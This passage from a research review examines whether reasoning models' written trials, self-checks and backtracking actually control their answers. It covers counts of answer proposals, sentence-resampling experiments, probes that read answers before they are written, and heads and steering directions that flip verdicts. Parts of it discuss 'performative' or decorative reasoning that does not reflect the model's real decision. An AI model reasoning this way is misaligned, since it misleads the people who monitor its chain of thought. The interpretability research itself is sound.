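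| Model | One distinct answer | Two | Three or more | Average proposals per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.8% | 10.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 89.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 6.9 |
| Distilled R1 | 87.6% | 9.3% | 3.1% | 5.7 |

Most apparent retries therefore return to the same answer. If the traces in the "three or more" column had exactly three answers each, Olmo's average trace would contain 1.19 distinct answers. About 0.19 of the 9.2 proposals after the first, or 2%, would then be new. The same calculation gives 2% for Qwen and 3% for the distilled model.

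The number of proposals also overstates the number of checks. If a model writes "So the answer is 10" and repeats it in the next sentence, the judge counts two proposals, even though the model checked nothing in between. Omitted traces could instead make the figures too low. The analysis excluded the roughly 3% to 9% of traces that didn't reach a final answer, and a model that runs out of space may still be trying new answers. But even if every omitted trace contained several answers, at least 80% of each model's traces would contain only one.

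These counts are compatible with a serial tester whose first candidate usually passes, but also with a model that settled on its answer before it wrote anything. Both would produce mostly traces with one answer. If each of a serial tester's candidates had the same chance p of passing, p would equal the share of traces with one answer, and the share with three or more would be (1 − p)². For Qwen, this predicts 1.1%, but the actual share is 2.7%. The other two models also have more traces with three or more answers than predicted. A mixture of easy and hard questions would produce this excess, as in the earlier example of pooled Sokoban levels.

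How often a model tries a new candidate also depends on the type of question. Olmo gave a single answer in 95% of its traces on the 2026 AIME, a maths competition for strong school students, but in only 79% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. A model can switch between the listed options on a multiple-choice question, whereas on the AIME it has to calculate a new answer.

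### Rejected steps that never become answers

A model can also propose and reject many things that aren't answers to the question. One AIME problem in Cheng and colleagues' data defines two sets of whole numbers as cousins if they share no members and the members of one can pair off with the members of the other so that each pair differs by exactly 1. The task is to find the smallest possible size of a set with exactly 4,040 cousins, and the answer is 107. In its trace, Olmo considers the set {0, 2, 3}, works out that it has only one cousin and dismisses it as unhelpful. It then proposes 107. The judge counts 107 as a candidate but not the rejected set, although the set is the clearer case of a candidate that failed a check.

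The definition of an answer proposal also excludes guesses such as "maybe the answer is 5" and lines that contain only arithmetic. On Countdown, a line such as "25 × 4 + 8 − 6 = 102" wouldn't count, so a model could try twenty combinations but have only one proposal recorded.

Models could also try out methods, cases or single steps before they reach a first answer. In Kang and colleagues' traces, the text up to the first candidate answer made up 52% to 83% of the total, depending on the model. A low count of distinct answers is therefore weak evidence about serial testing of this kind, and researchers would need a definition suited to the task to count these trials.

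### Cutting the trace short

Kang and colleagues studied 3,427 traces from each of eight models on five sets of maths problems to find out whether the text after the first candidate answer matters. In more than 90% of steps from one candidate to the next, a correct answer stayed correct or a wrong answer stayed the same. For most models, fewer than 2% of these steps went from a wrong answer to a correct one. The team concluded that the later text mostly confirms the first answer.

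The 2% figure understates how often wrong first answers are corrected, because most first answers were already right. Qwen3-8B's first answers were right 81.2% of the time on average and its final answers 84.7%, so the text after the first answer removed a net 19% of the errors (3.5 of 18.8 percentage points). For the other seven models, the net reduction was between 7% and 17%.

Some of these apparent corrections may be mistakes by the judge. The gains were largest on Olympiad Bench, at 3 to 9 points. Answers there take varied forms, and a judge could mistake an incomplete answer for a wrong one. On the 2024 AIME, where every answer is a whole number, the change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.

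The team then stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a candidate answer. Accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and the text became 30% shorter. The error rate rose from 2.6% to 5.6% on Math500, the easiest set, and from 29.2% to 35.0% on the 2025 AIME. The text after the first answer thus changes some outcomes even on easy problems, although part of the loss may come from stopping at sentences the detector mistook for answers.

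Training improved the first answer far more than the corrections. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 4.6 points in one and 7.7 in the other, while the contribution of the later text grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. In another experiment, they varied the share of training examples containing a real correction, from none to all. Whatever the share, a wrong candidate was followed by a right one only 4% to 6% of the time.

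A serial tester that makes better proposals has less to correct, but its checks should still catch the wrong ones. A success rate of 4% to 6% suggests that the written checks seldom do. But this rate is per proposal, and a model often repeats a wrong answer several times before changing it, so the rate understates the chance that a wrong answer is eventually corrected.

### Replacing a sentence

Stopping a trace at the first answer can't show which earlier sentences led to it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested individual sentences by making the model continue from the same point many times. They used a distilled R1 model with 14 billion weights and ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace. At each sentence S, they generated 100 continuations with S in place and 100 in which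 the model wrote a new sentence T instead. They then compared the final answers:

importance(S) = D_KL[p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A)],

where A is the final answer with S in place, A′ is the final answer without it, and T ≉ S means that only replacements with a different meaning count. D_KL measures how far two distributions differ. If 80 of 100 continuations are right with S and 40 of 100 without it, and all the wrong answers are the same, the importance is 0.38. If the answers don't change, it is 0.

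Planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, had more influence on the final answer than calculations or recalled facts. Once a model has decided what to calculate, it will usually write much the same calculation if it has to write it again. The older method of interrupting the model and forcing it to answer ranked calculations highest instead. A forced answer doesn't show the effect of a decision that matters only later in the reasoning.

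One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five base-16 digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. At sentence 13 it starts converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer jumps. The conversion gives 419,430, which takes 19 binary digits. The model then notes the conflict with 20, rechecks its arithmetic, and explains that the leading zero in the first digit's binary form, 0110, doesn't count.

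The backtrack in this trace clearly matters, but it isn't a clean example of serial testing. The model rechecks 20 by another route, gets 19, and rejects 20 only after comparing the two, whereas in serial testing it would reject 20 before looking for another answer. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to individual sentences and measured the effect on later ones. Blocking the sentence that starts the recheck of 20 strongly affected the sentence that notes the conflict and the one that explains it.

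The experiment covers only 20 traces, on problems chosen because the model's answers were uncertain. Bogdan and colleagues also left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. They therefore studied the part of a trace in which the outcome is still open, while Kang and colleagues studied what follows the first answer. This difference explains how backtracking can appear influential in the first study and mostly without effect in the second.

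Replacing a single sentence can also understate its importance, because models often write the removed idea again later in the trace. If losing an idea altogether would cut the success rate from 90% to 40%, but the model comes up with it again in 80% of continuations, the measured drop would be only 10 points. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes this problem and proposes comparing traces from which the idea is completely absent.

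### Checks that change nothing

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, altered the numbers in a step by small random amounts and then forced the model to answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. Their score for a step is

TTS = ½(|a₁ − a₀| + |b₁ − b₀|),

where a₁ and a₀ are the model's confidence in its original final answer with the original and the altered step, and b₁ and b₀ are the same quantities when the earlier steps are also altered. For example, if altering a step lowers the confidence from 98% to 97% in the intact trace and from 30% to 10% in the altered one, the score is 0.105. The second comparison matters because a step may look unnecessary only when other steps already contain the same information.

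Zhao and colleagues call steps that score 0.005 or less decorative. On a standard set of maths problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when it was given its own trace without the lower-scoring half of the steps.

Some of the decorative steps are self-checks. In one example, the team corrupted the earlier working but left a correct check in place, and the model still gave the wrong answer that followed from the corrupted working. A check that controlled the answer should have prevented this. In similar cases, changing the hidden state at the check made the model give the right answer about half the time, so the written check contained information that the model could have used but didn't.

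A low score doesn't prove that a step is idle, though, because the method relies on forced answers, which missed the turning point in the binary-digit example. A sentence that starts a decisive calculation may not affect an answer forced immediately after it.

The effect of a successful check is also hard to measure by forcing an answer. When a serial tester's candidate passes, the check leaves the answer unchanged and lets the system stop. Altering the check might make the model retry, but it can't retry if it is forced to answer. A better experiment would flip the written verdict, as proposed earlier for hidden verdicts, then let the model continue and count how often it proposes a new candidate.

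### Reading the answer before the model writes it

If a model has settled on its answer before it starts writing, the written trials can't be the search that found it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer partway through a trace: a probe that combines hidden states from all the text so far, an answer the model was forced to give at that point, and a separate language model that read the text and named an answer only if the trace had indicated one.

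On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, long before the reader could name an answer. On GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The team measured the difference between how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose during a trace. A value near zero means they rose at about the same rate.

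| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning on the easier test largely performative, because the model keeps writing as if undecided when its answer is already readable. They consider the reasoning on the harder test genuine. The contrast is sharp for DeepSeek-R1 and much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose figure on GPQA is still more than half its figure on MMLU.

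An early reading could also be a candidate the model has not yet checked. Suppose a model forms an answer at once, checks it in writing, and replaces it in 10% of cases. A perfect probe for that first candidate would predict the final answer 90% of the time from the first sentence, even if every check was real. The other 10% of cases would show whether the checks matter, because if they do, the probe's reading should change after the model writes that the candidate failed.

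Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe's reading shifted substantially. Such reversals were rare when the model's confidence was high throughout, so they aren't just a habit of style. But results were inconsistent on whether a written reversal coincides with the shift in the hidden state. A reversal is a sign of the model's uncertainty about the question, but it may not mark the moment when a candidate fails.

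The team also used the probe to stop the models early, once the probe's confidence was high enough. This cut the text by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy. The rule selects cases where the model is likely to keep its first candidate, so the result shows that much of the text is unnecessary in those cases, but not that checking is useless when the model is unsure.

### How difficulty shifts the balance

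How difficult a question is depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues gave the MMLU questions to a family of R1 models of different sizes. The probe could read the largest model's answer almost immediately. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. A question that a large model answers from recall can therefore require reasoning from a small one.

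Studies seem to disagree about whether models backtrack more on hard problems, but the results below fit a model that searches in writing when a problem is hard and mostly repeats itself when it is easy. Kang and colleagues found more repeated answers on easy problems. DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged 6.3 candidate answers on Math500 and 3.7 on the harder 2024 AIME. Kim and colleagues found more conflicts and shifts of perspective on hard problems, but they counted these anywhere in the trace, including the long stretch before the first answer, where a hard problem leaves more to try.

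In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through grids one step at a time towards a goal. They trained decoders to predict its next ten moves from its hidden state either just before or just after it reasoned. The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. But it was better at predicting all of the next five moves from the state before reasoning, getting them right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

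The model thus has a rough plan before it writes anything, and reasoning makes the next move clearer but later moves less clear. This suggests, with some uncertainty, that the reasoning does more than narrate a finished decision. Arghal and colleagues note that after reasoning, the model's probability for its chosen move is close to 1. The decoder therefore misses about a third of the decisions that the model has already made, and it may miss settled decisions before reasoning too. Like the Sokoban probes, it may also miss routes that the model considered and dropped.

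On balance, written trials seem to affect a model's answer when it can't find one quickly, and to have much less effect once it has one. Even on hard problems, a lack of written trials is only weak evidence that a model isn't testing candidates, because it may test them in its hidden state.

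## Inside reasoning models: the signals that accept, reject and trigger another attempt

When a language model writes "this works" or "not 28" after an attempt, the verdict may control whether it tries again or may only be commentary. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) found the clearest case so far of a check that controls the attempts. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B, a general language model with 3 billion weights, on Countdown. Training made the model's traces so uniform that every attempt ends in a written verdict, which let the team examine the hidden state at the moment of each decision.

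### From 20, 14 and 40 to 28

One problem asks for 28 from the numbers 20, 14 and 40. The model makes five attempts:

| Attempt | Result the model writes | Verdict the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 − 20 | −10 | not 28 |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | not 28 |
| 40 × 14 / 20 | 28 | this works |

The first result is wrong, because 40 − 14 − 20 is 6. The error makes no difference here, but it does in another of the team's examples, where the model has to make 46 from 3, 87 and 38. Its first attempt, 87 − 38 − 3, is correct, but the model calculates the result as 113 and rejects it. The check apparently compares the number the model has just written with the target, without testing whether the arithmetic is right.

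To make that comparison, the model has to attend to the target in the prompt. Lee and colleagues searched for attention heads that put at least 10% of their attention on the target when the model had just reached a correct result. They found 33 among the model's 576 heads, nearly all in the first 22 of its 36 layers. Later layers contain some units that promote words such as "success" and "correctly", and others that promote words for failure, often in Chinese.

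The team found these units with a linear probe trained on the hidden state just after the model had written a result. After the first few layers, the probe usually separated right results from wrong ones with over 90% accuracy. The team then picked the 50 units in each layer whose output was closest to the probe's direction for a right result.

To link the heads to the units, they calculated from the weights how strongly each head would activate the success units. They then switched off the highest-scoring heads one at a time until the model stopped accepting correct results, which took three heads, all in layer 17. With those three off, the activity of most success units fell to around zero or below.

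### Switching off the check

The main test used 300 problems on which the model had found a correct solution and accepted it. The team switched off heads only when the model was about to write a verdict, so the heads still worked while it proposed attempts. With the three heads off, the model rejected correct results in nearly every case and kept writing new attempts. Switching off three randomly chosen heads didn't have this effect.

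The success units matter less than the heads. When the team set them to zero, the average probability of "this", the first word of "this works", fell from 0.98 to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7 (the paper gives several figures), but "this" was still the most likely word. Setting the failure units to zero as well made the model reject more correct results. Those units should be inactive when a result is right, but an inactive unit in this network still outputs a small negative value. This weakens the "failed" signal and pushes the model slightly towards "success", and setting the units to zero removes that push.

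Lee and colleagues also changed verdicts the opposite way by steering the model, which means adding a fixed direction to its hidden state as it writes, in this case the probe's direction for a right result. On the problem with target 46, the model reached 52, announced that it had found the answer and stopped. On another problem it accepted 66 as 68. On a third it declared success but soon wrote "No luck" and carried on. The team gives only these three examples.

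Together, these experiments come close to the third signature, in which the verdict controls whether the system stops or proposes again. The candidate is already written when the edit changes the verdict, so the edit leaves the candidate untouched, which is hard to achieve in a Sokoban agent. The evidence is incomplete because switching off the heads removes the target from the comparison, and the model may just write "not" by default when it finds no match. A stronger test would replace the target inside those heads with the target from another problem. The model should then accept the first result that matches the replacement.

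### Routine attempts, real check

The order of the attempts looks routine, and a fixed learned policy could produce it. In the first example, the model keeps the numbers in the same order and works through the combinations of plus and minus before it tries multiplication. The fourth signature, a memory of rejected candidates, is weak or absent, even though every failed attempt remains in the text. When the model had to make 74 from 30, 90, 27 and 19, it wrote the same failed attempt three times in a row and never tried 90 + 30 − 27 − 19, which works.

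Neither point rules out serial testing. The Countdown model proposes by routine, but the check decides when the routine ends.

Reinforcement learning probably didn't create this check. Before that training, Qwen2.5-3B could already solve Countdown in the same format if the prompt contained five worked examples. Switching off the 33 heads again made the model reject correct results nearly every time, at least at first, but switching off only the three in layer 17 did so less often. Lee and colleagues suggest that training strengthened an existing check and concentrated it in a few heads.

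They also tested a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion weights. The check was much more spread out in this model, so they had to switch off 351 of its 1,920 heads, and even then most of the effect was temporary. The model would label a correct result as wrong and then write something like "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." The team takes this as a sign of a larger checking mechanism. But if the team switched the heads off only at the verdicts, as in the small model, the heads were working again by the time the model wrote "Wait", so the same heads may have made the correction.

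Countdown also makes checking unusually easy, because the prompt contains the number the result has to match. Most maths questions don't give the target, so a model has to judge an answer from general knowledge or by working it out again. Lee and colleagues expect similar signals in such cases but don't know where in the network these would be.

### Holding a verdict and acting on it

A model could also have an accurate verdict in its hidden state and make little use of it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, separate the two steps in a simpler decision, whether to answer a multiple-choice question or abstain. In their account, the model first forms a confidence c in its answer and then compares it with a threshold T. For questions of equal difficulty, their formula amounts to

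P(abstain) = σ((T − c) / τ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and τ sets how loosely the model applies the threshold. Suppose c is 0.9 and τ is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.8, the model abstains 12% of the time. With a threshold of 0.95, it abstains 73% of the time, although its confidence is the same.

Kumaran and colleagues measured four models' confidence on 1,000 questions they had to answer, then gave them the option to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or content did. One model, Gemma 3 27B, abstained less when steered towards high confidence and more when steered towards low confidence. The team built the steering direction from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the direction may partly encode the decision whether to abstain.

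The formula also describes a serial tester if "try again" replaces "abstain". In that case, c is the verdict and T is the pass mark. A model with a very high T will keep rechecking answers that its hidden state indicates are probably right.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, found what looks like this pattern. They split the traces of six reasoning models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used another language model to identify the answer each stretch reached. They then trained small probes to predict whether each answer was correct, using the reasoning model's hidden state at the end of the stretch. They measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. Nearly all the probes scored above 0.7, and the one for a 32-billion-parameter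 model scored above 0.9 on AIME problems, although that test had only 104 answers. The probes were also fairly well calibrated, so about 80% of the answers they rated 80% likely to be correct were correct.

Zhang and colleagues stopped an 8-billion-weight model at the first answer whose probe score passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model wrote 24% less text and its accuracy on a standard set of maths problems was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. With a threshold of 0.9, it wrote 19% less and lost no accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for stopping on the probe's score with a similar amount of text. The hidden state therefore contains useful information about which answers to keep.

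The team concludes that the model fails to use this information fully. Whether that is a failure depends on the penalty for extra text. If training rewards correct answers and doesn't penalize length, it makes sense to keep checking an answer that is 90% likely to be right.

### Reading difficulty instead of a verdict

A probe can predict correctness well by detecting how hard the problem is, even if it doesn't detect the model's verdict on a particular answer. Suppose half the answers come from easy problems, where 95% are right, and half from hard ones, where 40% are right. A probe that detects only whether the problem is easy or hard would have an AUC of 0.81, about as good as many of Zhang and colleagues' probes.

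Some of their own results fit this explanation. In the 8-billion-weight model, a probe could partly predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. Its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a stretch of text and 79% at the end. These figures overstate how well the probe predicts, because about 77% of the answers were right anyway. The AUC of 0.84 at the end is stronger evidence. A signal that appears before a new answer can't be a check on that answer, but it could be a forecast based on the difficulty of the problem or on how well the work is going. It could also be a judgment of an earlier statement of the same answer, since most traces propose one answer repeatedly.

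The probes also transferred unevenly between subjects. One trained on school maths had an AUC of 0.56 on logic puzzles, compared with 0.67 for a probe trained on such puzzles. Probes trained on logic transferred better to maths, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.81, but their scores were badly calibrated there. Probes that detected a general signal of correctness should transfer more reliably.

The best control is to compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem, as Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) did in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained probes to predict whether a whole trace would end in a wrong answer. On new problems, the AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 across five models. In the best case, the text gave little hint of the errors the probe detected. The model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 on wrong traces and 4.87 on right ones.

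Yuan and colleagues then had several models attempt each of 50 problems five times, and compared the probe's error scores for right and wrong traces on problems where a model produced both. In four ordinary models, the wrong traces scored higher, by 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations in three of them but only 0.13 in the fourth. In a distilled R1 model, the right traces scored higher, but that model had only 14 such problems and the difference could easily be chance. This is some evidence that ordinary models encode more than difficulty, but the test didn't confirm it for the reasoning model.

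### Why accuracy is the wrong test

Yuan and colleagues then tested whether the error signal could be used to correct mistakes. Removing the error direction from the hidden state raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and at one setting lowered it by 6. Blending in hidden states from a correct trace did more harm, reducing one model's accuracy to zero at one setting. They concluded that the signal is diagnostic and not causal.

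That conclusion is too strong for a signal that works as a verdict. If an attempt gives 52 and the target is 46, removing the signal for "wrong" should make the model accept 52, as Lee and colleagues' model did under steering. Removing it can't turn 52 into 46. An experiment on verdicts should therefore measure whether the model stops or tries again, and accuracy may well fall when the edit works.

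In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) built a better setting for such an experiment. They trained a model with 3 million weights on a version of Countdown in which it writes BACK to return to an earlier set of numbers. For each set, researchers can calculate whether the target is still reachable. This label doesn't depend on what the model does next, which avoids the main weakness of the Sokoban probes.

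However, the paper's example of a dead end is wrong. It describes 425 as unreachable from 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450, but 450 − (50 / 10 × 3 + 10) = 425. The labels used in the experiments may still be right.

By the end of a trace, probes could predict whether the final answer was correct with an AUC of about 0.94. Steering along such directions didn't reliably improve the answers. Out of 256 problems, one version corrected 5 answers and spoiled 4, while another corrected 3 and spoiled 7. Steering did change how often the model wrote BACK and how long its traces were. Nwadike and colleagues mention this to show that their edits had some effect, but it is more relevant to serial testing than the accuracy figures are. For serial testing, the question is whether flipping the signal changes when the model goes back, but they report only that the effects followed no common pattern of better reasoning.

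### A direction that triggers backtracking

Researchers can also start from the backtracking and look for what precedes it. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, did this with 300 traces from a distilled R1 model with 8 billion weights. They calculated

v = (average hidden state shortly before backtracking) − (average hidden state overall)

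and added v to the hidden state while the model wrote. The model then used "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The most effective direction came from 8 to 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the backtrack, usually around the start of the previous sentence. It doesn't raise the probability of "wait" directly through the output weights, so it probably represents something more abstract than the word.

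Ward and colleagues then ran the same traces through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model for DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model. They found a direction similar to the first, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical. It triggered backtracking in the reasoning model about as well as the reasoning model's own direction, but neither direction triggered any backtracking in the base model. The base model therefore already has some of the signal, and training on reasoning traces seems to have made that signal trigger backtracking.

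It isn't clear what the signal represents. It is present through much of the text, including places where the model doesn't backtrack, and some backtracks happen without it. A verdict on a candidate should be more selective. The timing also fits a verdict poorly, because at the start of a sentence the model usually hasn't finished stating what it is about to abandon. The signal might instead concern a longer line of reasoning. Ward and colleagues suggest it is one of several cues the model combines, but they studied only one reasoning model.

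### Confidence and the next proposal

Cheng and colleagues looked for a signal that controls whether a model continues after proposing an answer. After each proposal, they added the start of a sentence in which the model rates its confidence from 0 to 9. They subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ones to get a confidence direction. Adding or subtracting this direction changed what the model did after proposals when it had not been asked for a rating.

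| Model | Chance that a backtracking word comes next: confidence lowered | Confidence raised | Number of further proposals: confidence lowered | Confidence raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | +0.36 | −0.22 | +6.0 | −6.2 |
| Qwen 3 | +0.42 | −0.22 | +4.9 | −2.0 |
| Distilled R1 | +0.40 | −0.34 | +3.3 | −4.4 |

For the first two columns of results, Cheng and colleagues edited the hidden state only at the end of the proposal. For the last two, they kept steering as the model continued from a proposal in the middle of a trace. On average, lowering confidence added 4.75 proposals and about 2,500 tokens, while raising it removed 4.18 proposals and about 1,300 tokens.

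Confidence tends to rise during a trace, so the direction might only detect how far along the model is. To test this, the team rebuilt the direction from high and low ratings at similar positions in the trace. This removed 83% of the difference in position but kept 89% of the effect on backtracking. Confident wording doesn't explain the effect either. Rewriting a proposal in confident language hardly changed the chance of a backtracking word, while steering at full strength cut that chance by 48% to 71%.

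They also built a direction from the difference between a trace's final proposal and its earlier ones. It changed the chance of backtracking about as much as the confidence direction did, but had little effect on the confidence ratings. This suggests that confidence influences the decision to continue and is not the same thing as that decision.

It is less certain how much the models rely on this signal when nobody edits it. The correlation between a model's stated confidence in a proposal and whether it stops at that proposal is only 0.15 over all proposals and 0.22 within a single trace. Because so few proposals are final, even a perfect predictor would score just under 0.6, so these figures are less weak than they look. But in traces that end in a wrong answer, the correlations fall to 0.01 and 0.13.

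The hidden confidence direction predicts stopping better in two of the models, Olmo (correlation 0.49) and Qwen (0.64), on a test set where the maximum is 0.87. In the distilled R1 model the correlation is zero, even though steering works well. Researchers can evidently use a signal to control retries even if it doesn't predict where the model normally stops. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their steering doesn't show that models naturally use the direction this way.

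Some traces also end with the model writing that it has spent long enough and will go with its current answer. In the formula above, this would be T falling while c stays low, much as Simon's house seller accepts less as the deadline approaches.

Moreover, Cheng and colleagues' main results count proposals, not distinct answers. Most traces contain only one distinct answer, so many of the extra proposals could be the same answer after another recheck. Low confidence would then trigger more checking but no new candidate. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) studies when models take back wrong answers, which is a little closer to rejection. Its probing and steering experiments show that a model tends not to take back a wrong answer if its hidden state represents the answer as correct. But the models seldom took answers back, and a serial tester must also try another candidate after withdrawing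 one that failed a check.

### More "wait", or more testing?

Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting words such as "wait", and Cheng and colleagues did so in part of their study. Steering could therefore make a model write "wait" more often without making it reject anything. Ward and colleagues found that even adding random noise to the hidden state made their model write "wait" more often, though less than their steering direction did.

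Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, show that the word "wait" and a new attempt at the problem do not always occur together. In the same distilled model that Ward and colleagues used, they looked for features of the hidden state that make "wait" more or less likely to come next. Strengthening many of the features that make it more likely produced only strings of "WaitWait". Strengthening some of the features that make it less likely led the model to return to its first approach and start again. On 100 maths problems, strengthening one of the "wait" features made the typical answer 45% longer and reduced accuracy from about 81% to 61%.

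The word "wait" has several uses even when the model writes it on its own. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts these uses by whether they come before or after the point in a trace where the probability of the answer jumps. The model tends to use "wait" to reconsider or extend its current reasoning before the jump, and to double-check or restate after it. Only some of the uses before the jump could be rejections, because the model also writes things like "Wait, that's interesting" and builds on its current reasoning.

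When Cheng and colleagues steered Olmo towards high confidence from the start of each trace, its accuracy on the 2026 AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. When they waited 5,000 tokens before steering, it was 79.2%. This suggests that some of the early doubts were useful and that the retries were more than a verbal habit. However, the five-point drop is only six traces out of 120, and early steering may also have affected the model's choice of method.

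A more direct test would take traces in which the model's first answer is wrong and lower the model's confidence just after that answer. If the edit only strengthens a habit, the model should write "wait" more often but return to the same answer. If low confidence works as a failed check, more continuations should contain a different answer, even if it is also wrong.
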